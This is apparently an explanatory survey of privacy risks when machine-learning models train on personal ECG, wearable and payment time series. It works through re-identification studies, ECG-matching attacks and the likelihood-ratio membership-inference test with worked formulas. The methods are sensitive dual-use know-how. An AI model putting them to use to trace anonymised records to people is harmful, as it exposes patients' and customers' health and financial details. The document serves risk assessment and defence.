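# Privacy and unauthorised access when machine-learning models use personal financial and health time series

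## Personal time series, the models that use them and the points of exposure

A personal time series is a sequence of measurements or events from one person in time order. Examples include heart recordings, smartwatch pulse readings, medical event histories and bank transactions. Hospitals, device makers, banks and payment companies now train machine-learning models on very large numbers of these series, which creates two privacy risks. The first is that someone may learn about a person by studying a model's outputs. The second is unauthorised access, in which someone reaches the records, models or related accounts without permission, or uses legitimate permission beyond its purpose. Assessing either risk requires knowing what the data look like, what the models do with them, and where copies and traces end up.

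### What the data look like

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard hospital ECG lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads, each of which measures this activity along a different axis. *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (2023), a dataset in PhysioNet's repository of medical signals for research, contains about 800,000 such recordings at 500 samples per second. Each recording is therefore a grid of 60,000 numbers (12 leads × 5,000 samples) that does not include the patient's name.

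A month of card payments contains much less data. *ID2Pattern* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company Ant International, divides the data in each payment event into identity fields (card, device and account numbers), descriptive attributes such as payment type and region, and numerical features such as the amount. If a customer pays by card forty times in March and each payment has eight fields, the month produces 320 values at irregular intervals. But anyone reading those values could see that the customer paid rent on the 1st, went to a pharmacy on the 4th and visited the same café at ten past eight every weekday. Banks often hold more than payment records. In *PRAGMA*, Revolut researchers Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) also fed their model data on how customers moved through the app, their trades and the messages the company sent them.

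### Windows

Most models can't take in a long recording whole, so developers cut it into windows, fixed-length stretches that each serve as one training example. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, used ten-second windows with a new one starting every five seconds. At that rate a half-hour recording yields 359 windows and a full day 17,279. One of their datasets, day-long recordings from people with high blood pressure, produced 2,296,925 windows from about 133 people, at one day per person.

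Neighbouring windows share half their samples, and even windows recorded hours apart show the same heart's characteristic beat shape. An assessor can therefore infer very little about how many people are affected from the number of training examples. It also matters whether a risk or guarantee is record-level (about one training example) or person-level (about everything one person contributed), because a guarantee that covers one window does not cover the other 17,278. If windows from one patient are in both the training and test data, even an ordinary accuracy test partly measures how well the model has learned that patient's characteristics.

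Short recordings such as ECGs also accumulate over a patient's repeat visits. The review *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) reports that the model ECGFounder was trained on 10.77 million ECGs from 1.82 million patients, an average of about six per patient.

A customer's payments can be divided into many overlapping records or kept as one long record. Zhao and colleagues build a separate sequence for every payment they want to score, containing that payment and the history before it. Forty payments can become forty training examples, the last of which contains nearly all the others. They examine each sequence over a short, a medium and a long window, since a device that is new among the last few payments may be familiar over the whole history. Ostroukhov and colleagues instead used one long history per customer. Their 26 million records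 contain 24 billion events from a 25-month period, or roughly 920 events each. These records correspond almost one-to-one with people, so a record-level privacy guarantee would come close to a person-level one.

### What the models do

Classification sorts a series into categories. *A Scoping Review of Deep Learning Methods for Photoplethysmography Data* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 460 papers on the optical pulse signal that smartwatches record, including models that label a wearer as having normal or high blood pressure and models that check each 30-second window for sleep apnoea. Another 27 papers use the pulse signal to identify the wearer. Forecasting predicts what comes next. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) describes Visa's payment model, which learns to predict the attributes of a cardholder's next transaction. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow,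 reports training data of six billion card transactions.

Filling gaps means restoring a missing stretch of signal or a missing field. It helps when a sensor drops out, but developers mostly use it to train models without labels, by hiding part of a series and training the model to restore it. Fraud detection scores a payment by how badly it fits earlier activity on the account. A customer who has long used one card and one phone and suddenly pays from a new device may have lost control of the account.

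An encoder turns a window into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other models can then use to do any of these jobs. Most encoders of interest here are foundation models, which developers train once on a large body of data and then reuse for many tasks.

In *MS-ECG-FM*, Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026) at Apple and MIT trained an encoder on 720,102 ten-second ECGs, each paired with a clinical note from the same patient, such as a discharge summary or a chest X-ray report. The encoder learned to place a recording's embedding near that of its own note and away from those of other patients' notes. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings for each of 98 diagnostic labels. The average AUC (a measure explained below, on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect) was 0.936. More importantly for privacy, the same embeddings gave an AUC of 0.89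 for end-stage kidney disease and 0.83 for scarring of the liver, which doctors don't normally diagnose from an ECG. Someone who holds an embedding may therefore have more of the patient's medical record than the patient or the hospital intended.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about seven billion parameters that scores live card payments at Ant International. When a payment arrives, one system fetches the histories of the user, the card and the device, along with a stored embedding that summarises the user's links to other users. The model then computes a risk score, and a third system combines the score with business rules to decide how to handle the payment. The whole process has to finish within 250 milliseconds. In a trial that began in June 2026, the 0.5% of payments that the model ranked riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared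 with 7.4% for an older production model. This improvement is a clear benefit to weigh against the model's privacy cost.

### The hospital and the bank

Two invented organisations will serve as running cases.

The hospital has 400,000 ten-second ECGs from 80,000 patients, plus day-long recordings from 150 patients of its clinic for inherited heart disease. It has trained an encoder on both and wants to share it with a university and a maker of wearable heart monitors. It could give them the parameters, or keep the parameters and run a service that returns an embedding for each window a partner sends. Cutting the 150 long recordings every five seconds yields about 2.6 million windows, more than six times the number of ten-second ECGs. Revealing that someone was in that part of the training data would also reveal their diagnosis.

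A bank has trained a model on two years of transactions from three million customers. It wants to offer the model to outside lenders and shops, which would send a person's recent payment records and get back a fraud or credit score. The parameters would stay on the bank's servers. Some lenders also want embeddings, and some want customers to connect their accounts to an app that would send the payment records automatically.

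### Where data can leak

| Point of exposure | The hospital's encoder | The bank's transaction model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | ECGs and the clinical notes that go with them | Payment histories, device and account numbers |
| Training updates | Messages to a central server, if other hospitals join the training | Saved copies of the half-trained model |
| Parameters | The file that partners download | A file on the bank's servers |
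| Predictions | Diagnoses from classifiers that use the encoder | Fraud and credit scores |
| Embeddings | One list of numbers per window | One list of numbers per customer, kept for reuse |
| Logs | Recordings that partners send to the service | Payments that lenders send, and the scores they get back |
| Connected accounts | A patient's wearable account, if the monitor maker links it | Bank accounts that customers open to a lender's app |

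The first point of exposure is the stored records, which remain after training ends. Ant's system has to look up a customer's history at every payment, so the live service depends on a database of records that an outsider would want. Records are also usually linked to other records. Lewis and colleagues, for example, could match ECGs to discharge summaries because both carried a hospital-visit identifier. Assessors should also check what papers mean by "anonymised". Ostroukhov and colleagues call their data "fully anonymised" but, in the same section, describe each history as "pseudonymised", which ordinarily means that a code has replaced the name and that somebody may still be able to reverse it.

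The information that leaks during training depends on who takes part. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a central server. These updates are calculated from patients' data, and an attacker can sometimes work backwards from them to that data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in medical language models, lists among the weak points the updates, the buffers that hold them in transit, the server logs and the checkpoints (saved copies of the model), which extortion groups may target.

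How a model is released determines how much an outsider can see. A partner who has the parameters can inspect every internal step of the model, and the hospital cannot take the file back. Publishing the parameters is nonetheless normal in this field. All ten earlier ECG models that Lewis and colleagues survey have public weights. The bank's plan gives lenders only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. This exposes less, but outsiders can still use queries to build an approximate copy of a model and study it, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks.

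When a model is in use, the form of its output affects exposure. Wang and colleagues distinguish services that return a single score per window from services that return embeddings, and add a third situation in which an outsider queries many windows from one person and pools the scores. Pooling needs no extra permission, only more time. Logs are also a point of exposure, but they are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as part of the model. PhysioNet evidently takes them into account. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) prohibits researchers from sending its restricted hospital data through outside companies' interfaces, and says that outside language-model services must not retain the data. Connected accounts carry the most direct exposure, since anyone who takes over the app's permission can read the payments without having to infer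 them.

These points of exposure differ in how an outsider gets the information. Some leak it through permitted outputs, as when a lender sends the bank permitted queries and works out from the scores that a certain person was a customer, without breaking into any system. Such leakage includes membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record or person was in its training data. Other points are exposed to intrusion into the system that holds the data, as when a thief copies the transaction database, which doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. NIST makes the same distinction and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to conventional cybersecurity.

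Each route of exposure needs its own remedy. Encrypting the database does not limit what the model's scores reveal, and differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record or person can change the result of training, does not protect a stolen database. NIST also notes that cryptography that keeps data confidential during training does not stop the finished model from leaking information about it. The two routes can also combine, because an intruder who steals the bank's parameter file can spend as long as they like examining the internals of a model that lenders see only through its scores.

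Sources disagree about how much weight the first route deserves. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell researchers to treat any model derived from its hospital data as sensitive, and to share it only under the same agreement as the data. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) objects to regulators' assumption that releasing a model is comparable to releasing its training data. He points out that an outsider with a model still has to mount an attack, and argues that most attacks look less effective in the real world than the literature suggests at first sight. PhysioNet's rule seems right as a default for a model that nobody has tested against attacks, and Domingo-Ferrer's objection is a good reason to do that testing.

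### How to read a test result

Suppose a tester tries to tell which people's ECGs were used to train the hospital's encoder. The tester already knows whether each of 1,200 people was in the training data, scores each one, and flags everyone above a threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not in the training data | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

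The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. A lower threshold would raise both rates, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.5 and 0.3, the member scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

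An attack with a middling AUC might be slightly better than guessing about everybody, or it might be certain about a few people and useless for the rest, which is much worse for those few. Privacy tests should therefore report the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate alongside the AUC. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the AUC was 0.647, clearly above chance, yet the attack identified no members at a 1% false-positive rate. Fraud models with nearly equal AUCs can also perform differently on the riskiest payments. On a synthetic card dataset, Han and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.987, to three decimals, for both PRAGMA and an older model, but PRAGMA caught 72% of the fraud within the riskiest 0.5% of payments and the older model caught 62%.

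The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many non-members are tested. In the table, 60 of the 70 flagged people are members. With the same 200 members among 100,000 non-members, the test would wrongly flag 1,000 people, and only about one flag in eighteen would be correct. A flag is therefore far more reliable for an outsider who already has a short list of likely members than for one who tests a whole city. Small tests also cannot measure low false-alarm rates. With 50 non-members, a single false alarm is already a rate of 2%, so a hospital that wants to know what happens at 1% needs at least a hundred people who were not in the training data, and preferably many more.

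## Checking whether records without names can be traced to people

Hospitals and banks usually delete names, addresses and account numbers before they share records. The remaining data can still identify a person, because hardly anyone else has the same heartbeat or sequence of purchases. Linking a record without a name to the person it came from is called re-identification. To check whether it is possible, an assessor lists what an outsider could know about someone in the data, such as a few purchases, the month of an operation or an older ECG, and then counts the records that fit. If only a few fit, the assessor still has to judge whether the outsider could correctly name the person behind one of them.

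The list should start from particular outsiders, since they know different things. A supermarket has loyalty-card records, a colleague may remember where someone had lunch, and an employer may hold step counts from a wellness scheme. For the hospital, the maker of heart monitors may already have recordings with names attached from customers who are also patients. For the bank, a lender may have kept last year's statements from loan applicants.

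### Counting the records that fit

Suppose a bank has one million cardholders, and an outsider knows that one of them, the target, bought something at a certain shop on a certain day. If one cardholder in 1,000 matches each known purchase, about 1,000 match the first. If purchases are independent, only one in 1,000 of those also matches a second, which leaves about one person besides the target. A third known purchase reduces the expected number of other matches to about 0.001. In general, that number is about N × pᵏ, where N is the number of cardholders, p is the share who match each purchase and k is the number of known purchases.

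The number of other matches averages one but varies between targets. Under the same assumption, about 37% of targets would have no other match after two purchases, and 99.9% would have none after three.

Habits mean that a person's purchases are not independent. Someone who buys coffee at the station on Monday probably buys it there on Tuesday too. If half of Monday's 1,000 customers come back, the second purchase leaves 500 candidates instead of the one that multiplication predicts, and Wednesday's coffee may rule out very few of those. Correlation can also help the outsider. Hardly anyone buys breakfast in Leeds and dinner in Lisbon on the same day, so that pair fits far fewer people than multiplication predicts. Multiplication gives a rough sense of scale, but an assessor should count matches in the real data.

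### The credit-card study

*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) examined three months of card payments by 1.1 million people at 10,000 shops in an unnamed OECD country. The data contained no names or account numbers and gave the day of each payment but not the time. For each customer, the researchers drew a few purchases at random from that customer's history, kept the shop and the day, and counted how many histories contained all of those shop-and-day pairs. In their illustration, a searcher knows that Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one history contains both visits, it is Scott's, and the searcher can also see that he bought shoes and what he paid.

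Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of people. If customers made forty purchases each, spread evenly over shops and days, two would be enough, because about 49 customers would use each shop each day and two known purchases would match an average of only 0.002 other people. More are needed in practice because real customers often use the same shops. Purchases drawn at random also tend to come from the places where a person shops most, which the researchers note makes each purchase less informative. Seven purchases were enough to single out every history they tested.

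Knowing the rough price of each purchase let an outsider single out 22% more people on average. Making the data less precise reduced the share of people singled out, but an outsider could compensate by learning about more purchases. When the researchers merged shops into clusters of 350, replaced days with 15-day periods and grouped prices into broad bands, four purchases were enough to single out fewer than 15% of people. Ten purchases were still enough to single out more than 80%, and a lender that has seen a month of someone's statements knows many more than ten.

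The risk varied slightly among customers. With four purchases known, it was 93% for women and 89% for men, and 93% for people with high incomes and 88% for those with low incomes. These groups differed most in how they divided their time among shops.

### Does a unique record identify anyone?

The researchers never linked a payment history to a name. Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues (2015) objected to the word "reidentify" for that reason in *Assessing data intrusion threats*, a letter to *Science*. They also pointed out that the 1.1 million customers were probably a small part of the country's population, and that the data left out cash and other banks' cards. A history that is unique in the sample may therefore not be unique in the country.

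Suppose a set of purchases fits five people in the country, one of whom is a customer of the bank. The set is unique in the bank's data, but an outsider who doesn't know where the target banks has only a one-in-five chance of correctly linking the record to the target. An outsider who knows the target is a customer can be certain of the match. They might learn this by seeing the target's card at a till, or through membership inference against the bank's model.

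De Montjoye and his co-author Pentland made a similar point in a reply published alongside the letter. They described a bank that shares its customers' payments with a retailer whose loyalty programme already links purchases to names. Other outsiders could use receipts, branded shopping bags or public check-ins at restaurants. They argued that if the target sometimes pays cash, the outsider needs only a few more purchases.

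Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer raised a further objection in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, published in *Science* in March 2016. (Domingo-Ferrer also expressed doubts about attacks on models in the later paper discussed above.) They repeated the point about samples and added that even a record unique in the whole population has no name until somebody links it to an identified source. They also complained that de Montjoye's team had not tried proper anonymisation. The team had coarsened shops, dates and prices separately, using ranges fixed in advance, so nothing prevented an unusual combination from remaining unique.

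Sánchez and colleagues instead proposed k-anonymity, which requires every record to match at least k − 1 others on the attributes an outsider might know (quasi-identifiers). An outsider who knows all of these attributes then has at best a 1/k chance of picking the right record. De Montjoye's team could not share the card data, so Sánchez's team used nearly four million discharges from Californian hospitals in 2009, replacing the values that the state had suppressed with plausible ones. About 75% of the records were unique on nine attributes, including age, sex, postcode, hospital and length of stay. After the researchers grouped similar records and gave each group a common range, none were unique. With k = 2, this also distorted the data less than the safest fixed-range coarsening they tried.

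The *Supplementary Materials* (2016) by Sánchez and colleagues show a weakness of the k-anonymity rule. In a small example with k = 3, one group consists of three patients who all have cancer. An outsider who can tell that a neighbour is in that group learns the neighbour has cancer without knowing which record is theirs. Sánchez and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter rule, t-closeness, which requires the sensitive values in each group to be distributed much as they are in the whole dataset.

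De Montjoye and Pentland (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"* that the hospital example was a textbook exercise that "bears no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets". They said such methods fail on these data sets, which have very many attributes per person.

For personal time series, their reply is the stronger argument. Each Californian record describes one hospital stay, and nothing connects two stays by the same patient. Sánchez and colleagues say that a code connecting the stays would raise the risk, and they call it "very rash" to allow such linking in a sensitive release. But a time series consists of linked events, and a model that learns from sequences needs those links. To make two years of payments k-anonymous, the bank would have to coarsen the histories of its three million customers until each customer shared a history with at least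 k − 1 others. This would probably remove most of what the model is supposed to learn from.

The objectors are still right that the 90% figure is the share of customers whom an outsider could pick out if that outsider knew four of their purchases and knew they were in the data. The bank can calculate the same share from its own records, and should test with the kinds of purchases a given outsider would know about. A supermarket, for example, sees only what people buy in its own branches, and those purchases are much more alike than four chosen at random.

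### Australian medical bills

In August 2016 Australia's Department of Health published the medical and pharmacy bills of 10% of the population, about 2.9 million people, from 1984 to 2014. It had removed names and some rare events, shifted every date by up to two weeks and replaced each patient's identity number with a code that was the same on all of that patient's bills. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, first showed that they could decrypt the doctors' codes, and the department took the data offline. They then tested whether they could identify patients without decryption.

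Teague first looked for her own record. Of the 17,310 women in the data who were born in the same year as her, 59 had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those lived in her state. No record matched her children's exact birthdays, even after she allowed for the shifted dates, so she concluded that she was not in the sample. If she had been, someone could have singled out her record with about as much information as a short online biography contains.

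More than 55,000 women in the sample had a pattern of childbirth that nobody else shared. Larger date shifts would have reduced this number only gradually. Shifts of up to 28 days would have left about 30,000 women unique, and shifts of up to 90 days more than 9,000, but errors of three months would ruin many studies of pregnancy.

The researchers then collected facts about politicians, athletes and other public figures from news stories and online biographies, and turned them into 43 searches. Seven returned exactly one record. The researchers think three or four of those matches are right, which is about what one would expect if one Australian in ten is in the sample.

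They could estimate this because the government also published counts of each medical service for the whole population, by month, state and ten-year age band. For one operation, the counts showed up to a two-in-three chance that the match was wrong. The researchers had also been fairly confident of finding a senator through his tuberculosis test, because the disease is so rare in Australia. But the national counts listed four such tests in the right place, period and age band, and the match turned out to be false. The counts also showed that 4,919 records in the sample each fitted only one person in the country, so anyone who knew one of those patients could have been certain of the match.

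Sampling protects some people more than others, and an outsider can sometimes measure how much it protects them. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* describes a statistical method for doing this when no national counts exist. Its model estimates how likely a particular match is to be correct, and that likelihood can be high even when few people in the population are unique.

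Culnane and colleagues also considered outsiders who hold large files of named data. Of the 2.1 million patients with bills in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a yearly total of government benefits that was unique in the sample. A health insurer that knew its customers' totals could match them to the records in bulk. A bank could probably do the same for anyone who had paid for a handful of appointments by card, so when another organisation checks whether its records can be traced to people, a bank may be one of the outsiders it has to consider.

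### Activity records

Few outsiders know a person's exact heartbeat or step count, so tracing a body signal to someone usually requires a second, named recording from the same person. The two recordings will never be identical, so software has to check whether they are similar enough to have come from the same person. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI research* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for finding a pattern that belongs to one individual before anyone has linked it to a name.

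*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether activity records without names could be traced to 14,451 people who had worn a movement sensor on the hip for a week in a US health survey. The researchers considered an employer that collects named activity data and then receives supposedly anonymous health records that include similar data. They trained a model on each person's activity from Monday to Wednesday, in 20-minute totals, and used it to identify the same person's activity on Thursday and Friday. The model also used six demographic facts, including age, education, income and country of birth. In the 2003–2004 survey, it matched 94.9% of adults and 87.4% of children.

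Most of this came from the demographic facts, as the results for adults in that survey show:

| What the model received | Adults matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Six demographic facts and activity | 94.9% |
| Six demographic facts only | 81.2% |
| Age, sex and activity | 32.0% |
| Activity only | 5.9% |

The 81.2% is partly a result of sampling, because in a whole country many of the 4,720 adults would share their six facts with someone else. Matching on activity alone identified about 280 of them, compared with one by guessing, so the signal is real but weak. Adding up activity over whole days instead of 20-minute periods reduced the top figure only to 87.0%, mainly because the demographic facts were still included.

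The study's design also helped the attack, because both halves of the data came from the same week, when a person's routine had little time to change. When a fifth of the people in each half were missing from the other, the success rate was still 90.5%, counting correct answers of "no match" as successes. The researchers expect the rate to fall substantially as fewer people appear in both halves. Assessors should always ask what the score for a result like this would be without the signal.

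### Heart recordings

ECGs identify people much better. Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues used 864,283 ECGs from 72,455 patients of a Boston hospital in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* (2025). A Siamese network passes two recordings through the same encoder and measures the distance between their embeddings. The researchers trained theirs on sets of three ECGs, two from one patient and one from another, so that it learned to place the same patient's ECGs close together and the other patient's further away.

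The researchers then ran a "motivated intruder" test, which the UK's data-protection regulator recommends. The intruder has one ECG from a known person and a collection of ECGs without names, exactly one of which comes from the same person. The attack succeeds if that ECG is the nearest in the collection to the known person's ECG. The researchers ran this test once for each of 21,737 patients whose data they had kept out of training.

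| ECGs in the collection | All ECGs | All ECGs, sex and age bracket known | Normal ECGs | Normal ECGs, sex and age bracket known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.2% | 91.4% | 89.4% | 96.3% |
| 1,000 | 62.6% | 78.4% | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 60.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 20,000 | 40.0% | 54.7% | not tested | not tested |

The 96.3% and 87.5% figures are for healthy-looking ECGs when the intruder also knows the person's sex and ten-year age bracket. The 40.0% figure for 20,000 recordings covers ECGs of every kind, with nothing else known, so the drop from 87.5% to 40.0% is not due only to the larger number of recordings. Random guessing would succeed once in 20,000 attempts.

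Disease made matching harder. Among patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that changes the shape of each beat, the success rate in collections of 100 was 64.6%. Longer intervals between recordings also made matching harder, because recordings from the same patient grew less alike over time.

An intruder also needs to know which matches to trust. The researchers accepted a match only when the nearest recording was much closer than the second-nearest. In collections of 1,000, 29% of searches passed this test, and 98.7% of those had found the right person, compared with 62.6% of all searches. An intruder could therefore identify a large group of patients almost without error.

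All the patients came from one hospital and had at least four ECGs, and the researchers did not test the network on another hospital's data. They used twelve-lead ECGs, not the single-lead signal of a smartwatch. The right recording was always in the collection, so the 98.7% figure doesn't measure how often the attack would attach the target's name to a stranger's record.

### When the target may be absent

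*Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has named recordings for only some of the people in an unnamed collection. The attacker trains a model on the named recordings and uses it to pick the most likely name for each recording in the collection, rejecting any match whose confidence is below a threshold.

The abstract reports an accuracy of 85%, but the results give 74% for an attacker who doesn't know who is in the data. At the best threshold the researchers tried, the attack wrongly matched 15.6% of the people whose named ECGs the attacker didn't have, and missed 12.8% of those whose named ECGs the attacker did have. If an outsider held named ECGs from ten of the 1,000 patients in a shared dataset, the attack would, at those rates, flag about nine of the ten and 154 of the other 990. Only about one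 flag in nineteen would be for one of the ten.

The study is also small, with 109 participants according to the abstract but 106 when the listed datasets are added up. They came from five collections with different sampling rates and heart conditions, which may have made some people easier to tell apart. The known people's training and test windows probably also came from the same recordings, which would make them easier to recognise than in recordings made months later. These results are therefore weaker evidence about the risk to a hospital than Macierzanka and colleagues' results, even though the attacker's situation is more realistic.

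### Larger collections

An accuracy figure means little without the number of people the system had to choose from. Hallaj and colleagues list nine ECG studies with accuracies from 91% to 100%. Four of them used the MIT-BIH collections, whose main arrhythmia set has 47 people, compared with the hospital's 80,000 patients.

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a method for forecasting how the success rate of identification changes with population size. The method groups people who look the same to the outsider. Someone alone in a group is always identified correctly, and someone in a group of four has a one-in-four chance. The expected success rate is the average of these chances over everybody. It falls as the population grows because the groups get larger.

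How fast identification success falls as the number of people grows depends on entropy and tail complexity. Entropy measures how varied the identifying information is on average, and what the researchers call tail complexity measures how much of that variety comes from rare values. Success can stay high for a while and then collapse when tail complexity is low, but it declines slowly when tail complexity is high. The researchers forecast that a technique that identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000 would identify only about 21% among 10,000. Yet they expect one face-recognition system, which does about as well among 100 people as methods that collapse, to pick out 62% of people from the world's population.

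The popular rule that 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone on Earth wrongly assumes that every combination of facts is equally common. The rule is based on 2³³ being about 8.6 billion. Forecasts from entropy alone had errors about eleven times as large as those of the full model.

Rocher and colleagues checked their forecasts against 476 measured curves. Forecasts based on tests of a tenth of the people were typically off by 5.1 percentage points for exact matches on fixed facts, 3.6 for matches on sets of events such as purchases, and 10.2 for machine-learning methods that match approximate signals. Heart recordings fall into the last group, but the researchers did not test any.

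In the Boston results for all ECGs, the success rate drops by about 17 percentage points each time the collection grows tenfold. If that trend continued, an intruder searching one ECG from each of the hospital's 80,000 patients would find the right person about 30% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because Rocher and colleagues found that simple curves of this kind can be very inaccurate, but it suggests that some patients could be identified even in a large collection. They also warn that even an average success rate of 5% leaves some people identifiable.

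Spending habits may also identify people in large populations. *Expanding the attack surface* describes an attack that builds a profile of someone's behaviour from one period and looks for a match in another, so the attacker doesn't need to know any event in the target data. Its accuracy fell only slowly as the population grew, in both location and grocery shopping records. Tournier and de Montjoye, who designed the attack, report that it identified 79% of people in location data covering half a million, and that its accuracy fell by roughly 1% a week as the profiles aged. A lender with last year's named statements could try a similar attack on the bank's records.

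The hospital can measure the risk before it shares any recordings. It should set aside one ECG per patient to stand for the copy an intruder might have, preferably one taken at least a year from the others, and search for each patient among 100, 1,000, 10,000 and then all 80,000 patients. It should repeat the searches with the target's other recordings removed, to find out how often the search produces a confident but false match. The 150 patients of the inherited heart disease clinic need a separate test. Their illness may make their ECGs harder to match, but an intruder who knows that someone attends the clinic has only 150 people to search.

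## Testing whether a model reveals whose data trained it

Membership inference means determining whether a person's data was used to train a model, usually from the size of the model's errors on that data. An outsider needs a way to query the model and a copy of the data, such as an ECG that the person gave to an insurer.

### Why training data get smaller errors

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the training windows. Some of what the model learns, such as the order of the waves in a heartbeat, is true of everybody and improves predictions for strangers too. The rest is specific to the people in the training data and improves predictions only for them. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting gap in accuracy in a model that forecasts brain signals. The model's errors averaged 13.9% of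 the signal's size for people in the training data and 22.3% for other people, even though the researchers had stopped training early to limit the effect.

A model can fit its training data much better than new data even when its accuracy on both is similar. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained an image classifier that was right on 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of new ones. Its average loss, which also counts how confident each answer was, was 71 times higher on the new images. They found that this ratio closely tracks how well membership tests work, so a developer can use it as an early warning that takes little computation.

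The gap also depends on how often the model is trained on the same data. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, studied Chronos, a family of forecasting models whose training files are public. They confirmed, value by value, that 299 stretches of US rain-gauge data were in those files, and compared them with stretches from nearby gauges that were not. Four membership scores based on the model's error had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.50, no better than chance. They estimate that Chronos was trained on each day of those records only about once. When they planted exact copies in further training runs, the copies became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures in most models, but in one model they were still undetectable after 320.

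### What membership discloses

Membership in a training set matters when the people in it have something in common, because it reveals that shared trait. A patient whose data is among the hospital's day-long recordings has inherited heart disease, while one among the 80,000 patients with ordinary ECGs is only known to have had an ECG there. Membership in the bank's training data reveals that someone holds an account there, which a creditor or divorcing spouse may not have known.

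### The likelihood-ratio test

The simplest test flags a window as training data if the model's error on it is small. This works badly because some windows are easier to predict than others. The error is small on a slow, regular heartbeat and large on an irregular one, whether or not the model trained on them. On the image classifier above, Jebreel and Sánchez found that this test caught 0.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, no better than guessing. A test that adjusted for the difficulty of each image caught 10.3%.

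That better test is the likelihood-ratio test, often called LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. To apply it to one window, the tester:

1. trains many reference models that resemble the target model, about half of them with the window in their training data and half without it;
2. records each reference model's error on the window;
3. fits one bell curve to the errors of the models that had the window and another to the errors of those that did not;
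4. measures the target model's error on the window and checks which curve fits it better.

The score is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the target model's error, *e*:

Λ = N(e; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(e; μ₀, σ₀²)

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors with the window in training, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities without it, and N(e; μ, σ²) = exp(−(e − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) is the height of the normal curve.

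Suppose the reference models that trained on a window have errors averaging 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the others average 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the target model's error is 0.21, the normal curves fitted to the two groups have heights of about 17.6 and 3.3 at that point. Their ratio is 5.3, so that error is 5.3 times as likely if the window was in the training data as if it was not. An error of 0.25 would give a ratio of 0.07, which is strong evidence that the window was not in the training data. The tester flags windows whose ratio exceeds a threshold chosen to keep false positives rare.

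Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that if the errors follow these bell curves, no other test based on the errors can catch more members at the same false-positive rate. Errors that cannot go below 0 or above 1 don't follow a bell curve well, so testers usually transform them first to remove these limits. Johansson and colleagues, for example, replaced a bounded percentage error *s* with log(s / (1 − s)).

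Testing a new person this way requires training new reference models on that person's data. The offline version of the test takes less computation because it uses only models trained without the window. It estimates how often such models would do as well as the target model. In the example, an error of 0.21 is 1.67 standard deviations below 0.26, and only about 5% of such models would have an error that low.

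Using a single reference model takes even less compute. In *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026) tested this approach on models that fill gaps in electricity readings. They divided the target model's error on a series by the error of one reference model of similar quality. A low ratio suggests that the target model was trained on that series. If a developer fine-tuned a public model on private data, the outsider can use the original public model as the reference.

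### From windows to people

Johansson and colleagues combine the scores of one person's windows by multiplying them:

Λ(person) = Λ(window 1) × Λ(window 2) × … × Λ(window n)

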